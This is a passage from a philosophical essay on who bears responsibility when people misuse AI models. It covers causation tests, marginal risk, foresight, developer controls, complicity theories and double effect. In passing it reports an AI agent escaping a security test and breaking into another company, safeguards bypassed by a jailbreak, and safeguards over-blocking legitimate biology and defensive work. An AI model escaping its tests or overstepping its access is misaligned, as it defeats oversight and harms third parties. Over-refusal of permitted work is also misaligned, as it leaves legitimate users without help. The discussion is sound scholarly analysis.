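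The same problem arises in simpler legal cases. If two hunters independently shoot a man through the heart at the same moment, he would have died even if only one of them had fired. The but-for test therefore clears both hunters, which can't be right.

Hart, Honoré and the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this. An act counts as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS), meaning a group of conditions actually present that was enough to bring about the harm but would not have been enough without the act. The first bullet and a beating heart in its path are enough for a death, but the beating heart alone is not. The same is true of the second bullet, so both hunters caused the death.

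Under this test, the first developer's release was a cause of the fake. The first developer's model, the photograph, a computer and the man's request were together enough to produce the picture. That group doesn't include the other two models, so without the first developer's model the rest would not be enough. The other two releases were not causes because the man never used those models, just as a poison does not cause a death if somebody shoots the victim before it takes effect.

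| Release | But-for test | NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| The model he used | Almost certainly not a cause | A cause |
| The two models he did not use | Not causes | Not causes |

The NESS test therefore defeats one version of the developer's defence, that somebody else would have supplied the model, because the developer still supplied it. But the test also counts the computer's manufacturer and the power company as causes, and it does not settle whether the man's choice breaks the chain.

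One criticism of the NESS test is that it makes someone who sells a gun to a killer a cause of the death, even if the killer already had another gun. The draft on Gardner's site reports that Hart and Honoré hesitated to call such help causal in the ordinary sense. One reply is to describe the outcome more exactly, as a death by that particular gun or, in the case of an image model, as that particular picture. Honoré mentions a deeper difficulty. Knowing that a group of conditions was enough requires reliable generalisations, and human decisions don't follow settled patterns. We can't generalise that a man with a photograph and an image model will make a fake, as we can that a bullet through the heart will kill.

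Sometimes nobody knows which model a wrongdoer used. Three developers of similar models could then each say there is only a one-in-three chance that it was theirs. The hunters could make the same argument if only one bullet hit and nobody could tell who fired it, since the chance for each would be only 50%. In the 1948 case behind this example, the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the bullet was not his or pay damages.

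Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, distinguishes the chance of the harm from the chance of causing it. If the developer had held back, the chance of the harm would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. Its chance of causing the harm would have fallen from 0.30 to zero, assuming the man is equally likely to use any of the three models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by the chance of the harm, while Braham and van Hees base responsibility on the chance of causing it. Beckers thinks people should first minimise the chance of the harm and then, where possible, the chance of causing it. The developer did neither, so on this view it can be responsible. But Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and leaves out what the developer would lose by holding back.

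Thomas Douglas considered the same defence when scientists make it, and gave three replies. The first is that individual restraint sometimes slows things down. In January 2012, researchers who had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets joined others in the field in agreeing to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas thinks that a delay of months or years could give governments time to write rules or prepare defences. But this was a small field acting together, so it is weaker evidence about a single company that holds back while its competitors carry on.

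His second reply is that even a slight delay may grow, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. That may be true of a new training method, but it is less convincing for a model that closely resembles two others, because anyone who wanted to build on it could use one of those instead.

The third reply is that someone may have a reason not to join a group that together does wrong, even if their own contribution makes no significant difference, as with people whose individual carbon emissions barely affect the climate.

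### Marginal risk

In debates about open models, people often frame the replaceability argument as a question of marginal risk, or how much risk a release adds beyond existing tools. This is close to the but-for question, except that it is asked before the event and answered with a probability. In their early 2024 assessment of open models, Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators also considered how well existing defences would cope and how easily people could build new ones.

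If a model explains something already in every chemistry textbook, it is misleading to count every misuse of that explanation as a result of the release. Measuring marginal risk avoids this mistake, but the result depends on the starting point. In the example, suppose the chance of a fake is 0.10 with no models, 0.75 with one, 0.88 with two and 0.90 with three. The first release adds 0.65, the second 0.13 and the third 0.02. The models are equally capable, so the difference comes entirely from the order of release. Each later developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total rises to 0.90.

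A small marginal risk can also mean many victims. If 100,000 men are in the same position, the third release raises the expected number of fakes from 88,000 to 90,000, adding about 2,000. But no one could say of any one woman that the release probably made the difference for her. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide to whether a company should release a model than to whom a particular victim should blame.

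### Experiments on causal judgment

Hart and Honoré claimed to describe common sense, so researchers can test their claim. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan", but Summers thinks experimental psychology can make the principles more exact. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) applied this method to AI. They recruited 50 people for their first study and about 160 for each of four more through the online platform Prolific. The participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and spoke English as their first language.

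Participants all read versions of a story in which, after a request from a user called Henry Brown, a widely used general-purpose AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen what happened. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

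In the first study, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average rating of 80 as a cause of the harm and Brown 42. In the second study, some participants read that Brown had told the AI to break into the accounts, and they rated him 82 and the AI 62. This fits Hart and Honoré's principle, because participants rated whoever had chosen the crime as the greater cause. The AI's ratings were almost the same whether it chose only the means or also decided for itself to seek money and power.

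In the third study, the AI and Brown swapped roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Participants rated Brown as the greater cause whether the AI had told him to hack the bank or only to make money.

The fourth study added the developer, which was at fault in both versions. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping.

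| Version | Rating | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| | Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| | Foresight | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| AI chooses the hack | Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| | Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| | Foresight | 25 | 61 | 62 |

The developer's ratings are a problem for Hart and Honoré's general rule. In the first version, Brown made a free, deliberate and informed choice to rob a bank, which should have broken the chain of causation from the developer. But participants rated the developer's causal role almost as highly as Brown's, and the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been applying something like the exception for opportunities, since the developer knew what the AI could do.

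Adding a careless developer also reduced how much people blamed Brown when he was a careless user, but not when he was a criminal one. When the AI chose the hack, Brown's average rating as a cause was 51 in the second study, which had no developer, and 38 in the fourth. His blame rating fell from 50 to 36. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. When Brown ordered the hack, his ratings for cause and blame were about the same with or without the developer.

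It is not certain that the developer caused that drop, because the comparison is between different groups of participants who read slightly different stories. The fifth study had no developer, but Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI chose the hack, Brown's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. Naming more parties of any kind may make people think less about the user.

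The experiments used a single story about a bank, so they can't show how people would judge a fake sexual picture, where the victim is one person and the user knows her. They also had no careful developer, no open-weight model and no author of a method paper. The high ratings for the developer may therefore reflect its bad conduct more than its place in the chain, as Hart and Honoré's principle about abnormal events would predict. The participants were paid volunteers answering alone online, not jurors who had heard both sides and a judge's directions. Even a perfect survey would show only where people place responsibility, and they could be wrong. Repeating the story with a developer that had tested its model thoroughly and found nothing alarming would help show whether people blame developers for making the tool or for being careless with it.

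## What a developer can foresee and prevent

In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, the developer had learned from its own tests that its AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but it did not know that Henry Brown would attack Zonda National Bank. The developer had *general foresight*, because it could expect somebody to commit a crime of this kind, but lacked *particular foresight*, which would have meant knowing who would do it, to whom and when. Basic researchers who say they could not have foreseen a misuse often mean only that they lacked particular foresight. Whether that excuses them, or the developer of a general-purpose model, depends on which kind of foresight responsibility requires.

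### A thousand cases a year

Suppose a billion people use a model, and each year one user in a million does something seriously harmful with it. The developer should expect 1,000 serious cases a year. If users act independently, the total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100, and the chance of a year with no cases is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. But the developer cannot predict which users will cause the harm, because each has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

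Monitoring users has limited value when very few of them misuse the model. Suppose 1,000 of a model's billion users misuse it each year, and a filter flags 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each year the filter will flag 990 misusers and about ten million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 will have misused the model.

The figures are invented, and real totals would vary more because users copy one another, as the wave of requests to Grok showed. But general foresight is possible even if the estimated rate is far off. If only one user in ten million did serious harm, the developer should still expect about a hundred cases a year. Such foresight is unreliable only for the rarest harms. At one user in a billion, the developer should expect one case a year, with a 37% chance of none.

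The same calculation explains part of the difference between a model and a published method. If 10,000 people read a paper and one reader in a million misuses it each year, the author should expect one case a century. The paper may lead to a model that a billion people use, but to foresee harm from that model, the author must also foresee what its developers will do.

### Which kind of foresight responsibility needs

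Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold developers responsible for "reasonably foreseeable" uses, even ones they neither intended nor foresaw. They imagine a machine that kills a random person if somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who breathes at that rate without having heard of the machine causes a death but is not to blame for it. But a person who throws a rock at someone's head is to blame for the injury, even if he refused to think about where the rock would land.

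Their own subject is civilian AI that people use in wars. They argue that developers bear some responsibility for that use because everyone knows that armies and armed groups adopt such systems, though developers can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions. This argument requires only general foresight, so a developer need not know which army will use its model.

Forge takes a similar view in Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). He considers a scientist who works on reprocessing nuclear fuel to dispose of hazardous waste, knowing that people can also use the reprocessed fuel in weapons. Some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, held that people are responsible only for what they intend, which would clear her. Forge replies that we commonly hold people responsible for side effects they foresaw. He asks her to justify the project as if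 weapons were its main purpose and to offer the waste disposal as a reason not to abandon it.

Ordinary practice suggests that foreseeing harm in general creates a duty to take reasonable precautions, while foreseeing that a particular person will cause harm creates a duty to stop that person. Car makers can predict fairly accurately how many people will die on a country's roads next year, so we expect them to fit good brakes and seat belts, but we don't blame them for every crash. If a customer tells a dealer that he plans to drive into a crowd, the dealer must refuse to sell him the car.

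Chemical suppliers have foresight that falls between the general and the particular. They know that a few buyers want to make explosives or illegal drugs, and they can look for those buyers, for example by questioning a large order from a customer with no obvious use for it. Because they can sometimes identify such a buyer with little effort, we expect them to try.

Researchers who publish their methods cannot do this, but they may clearly foresee the general kind of harm when they decide to publish. Forge gives the example of the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who published nuclear data although his colleague Leo Szilard had urged him not to. The data turned out to be wrong, and Nazi scientists seem to have taken no interest in them. Forge still calls the decision irresponsible, because Joliot-Curie had been clearly warned about the kind of harm that might follow.

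A developer that expects a thousand serious misuses and takes every reasonable precaution is not to blame for them merely because it expected them. If it neglects precautions that would have prevented 600 of them, it is partly to blame for those 600, even if nobody can tell which ones they were.

### Whether unlimited uses make harm unforeseeable

A developer might answer that a general-purpose model has unlimited uses and nobody can foresee them all. There is good evidence that generality makes prediction harder. Wang and colleagues point out that the tester of a loan-default model knows the model's purpose and can compare its predictions about borrowers with whether they defaulted. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so testers measure broad abilities, such as reasoning, with sets of questions that often look little like the work people give it. High scores may therefore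 be a poor guide to how the model performs in real use.

A developer can foresee the worst uses of a model without foreseeing every use. It can list a few kinds of severe harm and test whether the model could help with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports such tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

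For some tests, Anthropic used a version of the model without its usual refusals, which shows roughly what somebody could do after getting past them. Specialists tried to plan attacks with it and rated its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook) to 4 (like a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. On a set of virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and added safeguards accordingly.

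OpenAI had similar knowledge of its own model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day of release, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already announced in August that it could not rule out abilities at this level.

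Developers can discover dangerous abilities they did not try to create. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had not specifically trained Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity, and that any skill the model had there probably came from general improvement. In that respect the company resembles a basic researcher. But it learned of the ability before release, so it cannot claim that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

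The tests have serious limits. The model more than doubled the experts' score on virology questions, but reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors in its plans and doses that were guesses. Anthropic doubts that its test of whether a model can get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening shows that the DNA would work, and it plans to drop the test. Anthropic's judgments about the thresholds are also uncertain. In June it called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September decision, noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May. After the next release, in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model was below CB-2 but complained that nobody could tell what score would have put it above.

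These tests also measure what a model can do, not how many people will use it to do harm, so they give no estimate of the one-in-a-million rate in the calculation above. Developers have to learn that rate from records of misuse, and a company that runs its own service has much better records than one that gives its model away.

A developer that avoids testing so that it can plead ignorance may still be negligent for failing to find out. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI developers with a tugboat operator who failed to acquire the means of learning about a danger. A developer that ignores warning signs from its own system is arguably in a weaker position than the operator, who never had the warning.

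Some harms remain unforeseeable even after careful work. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) imagine a developer of an agent for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The developer adds the best available safeguards to keep the agent away from other people's systems. Later a user connects the agent to a newer model, which gets round the safeguards in a way that nobody could have anticipated. Happe and colleagues think the developer still contributed to the harm but the case for blaming it is weak. Their example depends on nobody being able to anticipate the failure. But a developer in 2026 knows that better models appear every few months, so it can at least expect users to replace the one it tested.

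### Weighing the good uses

A developer who foresees harm still has to decide whether to go ahead, because the same work may also do a great deal of good. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Thomas Douglas proposes choosing the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Douglas's example is a scientist deciding whether to find out how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. Douglas assumes that one event does not affect the chance of the other.

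| Outcome | Probability | Lives saved or lost | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | +5,000 | +2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −2,500, an expected loss of 2,500 lives. Abandoning the project scores zero, so the scientist should abandon it. The calculation weighs good uses the same as bad ones. If the vaccine would save 15,000 lives instead of 5,000, the total would be +2,500 and the scientist should go ahead. In real cases someone else might produce the same knowledge anyway, so Douglas would compare the total for going ahead with the total for holding back, which would no longer be zero.

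How one counts a general-purpose model's good uses may decide the answer. Nearly all of a billion users do something harmless, and if each gains a little, the gains may add up to more than the damage from a thousand serious misuses. Forge would reject that sum because he thinks only preventing harm can justify a risk of harm. He would count a model's help in finding new medicines in its favour, but not its help in planning holidays. Douglas's method could let many small conveniences outweigh a few ruined lives, while Forge's might forbid things most people accept, such as driving for pleasure.

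The main objection to the expected-value approach is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the flu example, the answer changes if the chance of an attack is 2% instead of 5%, and no one could measure the difference. Judgments about AI and catastrophe are even more sensitive to the probability chosen. If an epidemic would kill a million people and a model raises the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives a year, compared with one life every ten years if the increase is 1 in 10 million. Developers' current tests cannot distinguish between those two probabilities.

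Douglas accepts that an expected value calculation is only an imperfect guide to what to do. He suggests that people could follow simpler rules in most cases, and use expected value to judge which rules work best. He also warns that people misjudge probabilities in their own favour. A company that earns money from releasing the model could do the same, which is a reason to let outsiders check its estimates.

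Even a perfect calculation would not measure blame. As Douglas notes, it counts a harm that a stranger deliberately causes the same as one the scientist causes directly, and many people think the difference matters. A developer also has options between full release and no release. It can often preserve most of the good uses while preventing some of the bad ones, and how far it can do so depends on how much control it keeps.

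### Control after release

| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes | Yes | Only small demonstrations |
| See misuse | Yes, though it misses some | Only if someone reports it | Only if someone reports it |
| Refuse a request | Yes | Only until a user removes the refusals | No |
| Ban a user | Yes, though the user may return | No | No |
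| Repair a fault | Yes, for everyone | Only in new copies | No |
| Withdraw it | Yes | No | No |

Developers of hosted models now combine several kinds of control. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers (small models that look for signs of abuse), searches past activity for misuse and acts against the people responsible. GPT-6 Astra also refuses more when OpenAI has flagged the user as high-risk, so the company can act on partial suspicion without banning anyone. OpenAI has also applied controls before release, pausing a large training run in 2026 and restarting it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

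A developer can also offer the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The application process lets Anthropic foresee something about how a particular applicant will use the model, as a chemical supplier can by asking who a customer is.

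A developer can also fix a hosted model after releasing it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around the safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

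These controls block good uses as well as bad ones, because the same knowledge often serves both. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. It adds that sophisticated wrongdoers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model's first biology safeguards stopped so much legitimate work that Anthropic later cut the number of blocks by about 85%, though it kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology.

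With an open-weight model, most of these controls stop working at release, because users can remove the refusals and run the model privately. Trusilo and Danks suggest hiding a watermark in the parameters so that investigators can later trace a misused model to its source. This may help identify a wrongdoer, but it does not prevent the misuse.

A developer's controls can also hinder the people they should protect. Happe and colleagues describe how an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with one of Anthropic's models, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Defenders who depend on hosted models need the models' developers to recognise legitimate defence, which is difficult when an attacker might ask for the same analysis.

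### Whether control should fix responsibility

A physicist whose discovery lay years away from a weapon could do little about the weapon, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they cannot prevent. If that is why distance from harm seemed important, then responsibility should depend on control, and the number of remaining steps matters only as evidence of it. A man can make a fake sexual image in about the same time with a hosted model or an open one, so the distance is similar. But the hosted model's developer may be able to read his request and refuse it. A developer that sees thousands of such requests and does nothing seems to act worse than one that cannot see them.

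Happe and colleagues support part of this argument, since they say that blame ordinarily requires the power to prevent a harm as well as the ability to foresee it. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones similarly asks who is in a position to notice the risks of dual-use research and what they are able or willing to do about them, rather than concentrating on what researchers intended.

One objection is that control over an AI system does not by itself make a developer responsible for every harm people do with it. A power company can cut off any house, but it is not responsible for every crime that people commit there using its electricity. Making it responsible would encourage it to spy on its customers. A similar rule for AI would push developers to read more private conversations and refuse more legitimate requests.

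If developers are responsible only for harms they have the power to prevent when the harms occur, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing its model for download. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and 1,000 people try to misuse each one. One developer hosts its model and stops 900 of them. The other publishes its model's files and stops nobody. The host may have to answer for the 100 cases it missed, while the other developer answers for none of its 1,000.

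A developer's responsibility for misuse should be judged by the control it had when it decided to release its model. A driver who lets go of the steering wheel cannot excuse a crash by saying that the car was out of control. Likewise, a developer that publishes its model's weights has full control until it does so, and it knows that it will have almost none afterwards. It must be able to justify giving up that control, given the misuse it should expect.

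Releasing a model's files openly can sometimes be justified. Open files let scientists inspect a model, let small firms adapt it, and stop a few companies from deciding who may use it. Hugging Face's defenders needed an open model. But the developer cannot repair a mistake after release, so it needs to know more beforehand than a company that hosts its model does, and to allow for tools that will make the model easier to misuse later.

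*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes a different incentive. A developer that kept its practices secret would be legally accountable for every reported effect of its model unless it could show that the model did not cause it. A developer that registered its training and inference practices (inference is running a finished model) with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. A company could then reduce its legal burden by disclosing more, without giving up control of the model.

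Control before release does not distinguish a researcher who publishes a method from a developer who releases an open-weight model, because both have full control before release and none afterwards. They differ mostly in foresight. The developer can test the finished model and find out that it draws convincing pictures of real people. A researcher publishing the first image-generation paper has only a technique, and the harm depends on what other people choose to train with it. Distance from harm therefore still matters as well as control, because it affects how much anyone can know at release.

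## Complicity without intent

Even if Hart and Honoré are right that only the man with the photograph causes the fake picture, the people who gave him the means may share responsibility as accomplices. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Thomas Douglas sets out the argument that a scientist whose work somebody misuses is at most an accomplice. But an accomplice can be seriously to blame, as someone who knowingly hands over a murder weapon is.

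Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book on the subject, the humanitarian doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin separate it from two things that people confuse with it. One is committing a wrong together. If a friend picks out the photograph and helps the man word his request, both commit the wrong and each is fully responsible for it. The other is a connection that contributes nothing, such as forgiving the man afterwards. The web essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* points out that silence can become a contribution. A neighbour who says nothing about the first picture did not help make it, but if the man makes a second because he knows the neighbour won't report him, the neighbour contributed to that one.

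It is less clear whether failing to prevent a wrong counts as complicity. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's ideas to fertility clinics that sell unproven extra treatments. On their account, a doctor who never offers these treatments but says nothing while colleagues do is acquiescent, not complicit, though she still has some duty to act. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks that failing to stop a wrong can make someone an accomplice, because preventing wrongs is everybody's concern. He thinks it usually doesn't, because most people are badly placed to stop others and do better to watch their own conduct. A company running an image service is unusually well placed to stop its users, and it does more than fail to prevent the fake, because its own computers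 draw it.

### Three accounts

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that someone can be an accomplice to a harm without making any difference to it. In *Problematic Accountability* (2010), he holds the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945 accountable for the firestorm even if no single man's actions affected the result. Each had a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together.

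Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* describes two of Kutz's examples from ordinary work. An engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that the company also puts them in land mines. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. Kutz thinks both are complicit, whatever they privately hope, because the engineer keeps working with the company and Miriam's work makes sense only as part of her funder's project.

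Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, applies a similar idea to people who help alone. A New Zealander named Larkin overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and, without telling them, went to stand guard outside. He arrived after the burglary was over, so the court did not treat him as an accomplice. Kutz thinks he would have been one if he had arrived in time, even if another lookout had shouted first and Larkin's presence had changed nothing. On this view, an accomplice's help need only be of a kind that could have contributed to the crime. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) objects that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume her actions and intentions help explain why it happened.

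Gardner thinks that anyone who takes part in another person's wrong must make a difference to it, and that accomplices do so through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. If someone pays a hit man to kill an enemy, the payment helps to cause the death, but only the hit man is the killer. So Gardner's account explains how a developer can contribute to the man's making the fake picture without being guilty of making it.

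Gardner also counts help that the wrongdoer didn't need as a contribution. If a burglar uses borrowed tools, the lender contributed to that burglary, even if the burglar would have got in without them. Kutz replies that lending the burglar a red shirt also changes which burglary takes place, but that nobody would call this helping. Gardner rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it, unless the person acted to stop the other from doing it.

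Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require a contribution but no shared project. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the Scouts. They set three minimum conditions:

- The person contributes voluntarily and not by accident.
- She knows that she is contributing, or is to blame for not knowing.
- She knows that the other person's act is wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.

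Above this minimum, they grade complicity with a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the accomplice acted and how much she knew. Badness measures how serious the wrongdoer's act is. Contribution depends on, among other things, how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong and whether anyone could reverse it. Shared purpose measures how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's aims. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but scores zero for responsibility, so he carries no blame. As written, the second half of the formula leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose could add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the shared purpose score already reflects the difference.

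### The author, the engineer, the manager and the company

Suppose that four parties contributed to the man's picture, though none of them wanted him to make it. A university researcher published the image-generation method before anyone had used it for fakes. The engineer who trained the model knew in general terms that people misuse such models. The manager saw the model produce sexual pictures of real people in tests and released it without a filter. The company sells access to the model, and the man made his picture with its service.

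The last column of the table multiplies invented scores between 0 and 1 for responsibility, badness and contribution, in that order. Shared purpose is zero for all four.

| | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Not complicit | Contributed, probably with good reason | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 |
| Engineer | Complicit in the careless release | Contributed; an accomplice unless she had good reason | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 |
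| Manager | Complicit in the careless release | An accomplice | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27 |
| Company | Responsible for the release, not complicit in the picture | An accomplice | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

On Kutz's account, none of the four is complicit in the fake picture, because none was pursuing a project with the man. Kutz's land-mine engineer differs because his own company made the mines, whereas a customer made the fake. But the maker of a "nudify" app who advertises it for undressing women does join the customer's project, and Lepora and Goodin's formula also counts that shared purpose. If he scores 1 for responsibility, 0.6 for contribution and 0.5 for shared purpose, his blame is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, about three times the manager's.

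Gardner agrees with Lepora and Goodin that all four contributed, but they disagree about when to ask for a justification. Gardner asks before calling anyone an accomplice, so if the contribution was justified, the author may never become one. For Lepora and Goodin, anyone who contributes knowingly is complicit and must justify doing so, even if the justification turns out to be good. Stanbury and colleagues express this by saying that complicity always brings some blame, though a person may not be blameworthy overall.

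Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if it mattered only in some of the ways the wrong could have happened. The company's model is only potentially essential, because the man could have used a rival company's model. The author's method is essential if every available image model relies on it. By that measure the author contributed more than the company did, and her low score comes mostly from how little she knew.

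Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, reaches a similar verdict on a biologist who publishes a way of making bacteria more harmful, which someone then uses in an attack. Ehni says the biologist may be like someone who left a pile of stones somewhere or explained how to make them, but not like someone who paid another person to throw one through a window. Leaving the stones or explaining how to make them is usually innocent, but it becomes negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw and he should have known it. Ehni thinks even a low degree of responsibility can be the basis of strict duties, and he considers four: to stop some research, to look for harmful applications, to warn the authorities and to keep dangerous results secret. He doesn't think these duties apply in every case, and he wants scientific institutions to take as much of the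 burden as possible off individual scientists.

Kutz would judge the same paper differently if its author worked for the company, because publishing it would then be part of a project that includes the product. The author might reply that she only does research, but Kutz thinks such denials make no psychological sense given what the person does all day. Pauer-Studer answers that some people are very good at deceiving themselves, and that a better test is whether the person's description of her work is coherent given the organisation's practices. By that test, a scientist whose employer trains models to sell them would find it hard to maintain that her work has no intended use, though a university scientist with no such funder could truthfully say so.

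### When the harm is certain in total

Companies whose models people misuse often say that they never intended it. The best-known philosophical support for this defence is the *doctrine of double effect*, which developed from Thomas Aquinas's explanation of why it can be permissible to kill an attacker in self-defence. It says that a person may cause a harm she foresees if her act meets four conditions:

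1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. She does not intend the harm.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the harm.
4. The good is important enough to make up for the harm.

In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke asks whether the doctrine of double effect applies to dual-use research. Her standard case is a driver whose brakes fail and who swerves away from children on a crossing towards a pedestrian. The driver foresees hitting the pedestrian but doesn't intend it, since she would still have achieved her aim if the pedestrian had escaped. Uniacke thinks dual-use research differs in two main ways. The driver can be almost sure of the harm, while a researcher often cannot say how likely misuse is. The driver also does the harm directly, while misuse depends on somebody else's choice.

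Her closest comparison for dual use is a bartender who takes the job knowing that, however careful he is, he will almost certainly one day serve someone who drives drunk and may kill somebody. A company with a billion users can be at least as certain that some of them will misuse its model. The first of Uniacke's two differences therefore doesn't apply to the company, though it still applies to a researcher whose paper has a few thousand readers. Fuller statements of the doctrine also give more weight, under the fourth condition, to harm that is certain than to harm that is only probable.

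A company that offers an image model can meet the first three conditions. Making pictures is not wrong in itself, and other users' benefits don't come from the fakes. The company does not intend the fakes if its plans would succeed without them, though that is less clear if it was counting on revenue from people who pay to make them. The fourth condition is much harder to meet, because the company has to show that the good outweighs a harm it knew would happen. The doctrine also requires people to achieve the good without the harm if they can, so the driver should sound her horn, and the company should stop its service from undressing real people if it can do so at a reasonable cost.

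Under the doctrine, lack of intent was never a complete excuse. Uniacke says that someone must answer for another person's wrong if she could reasonably foresee it and gave that person the means or the opportunity. Someone who does so also has a stronger duty to prevent that wrong than people have to prevent wrongs in general. The manager and the company meet both conditions. The author gave people some of the means, so whether she must answer for their wrongs depends on what she could reasonably foresee. The company's good intentions still distinguish it from the maker of the "nudify" app, but they do not excuse the missing filter.

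Uniacke's argument assumes that intention matters morally. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their outcomes, would ignore the company's intentions and compare the total good with the total harm. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do on balance, but they would still count the contribution as a wrong. In one of their examples, someone gives Sam a match knowing Sam will use it to kill a man, and Sam's bad intention taints the gift.

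A company that foresees misuse only in general does not know which of its users is Sam, so it seems to meet Lepora and Goodin's knowledge condition for the fakes as a whole but not for any single one. The woman in the photograph can fairly say that the company knew people would do this to women, but not that it knew somebody would do it to her.

### Many hands

Hundreds of people may work on a model, and each can say that their part was too small to deserve blame. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. People can also divide the relevant knowledge so that nobody knows enough to feel responsible.

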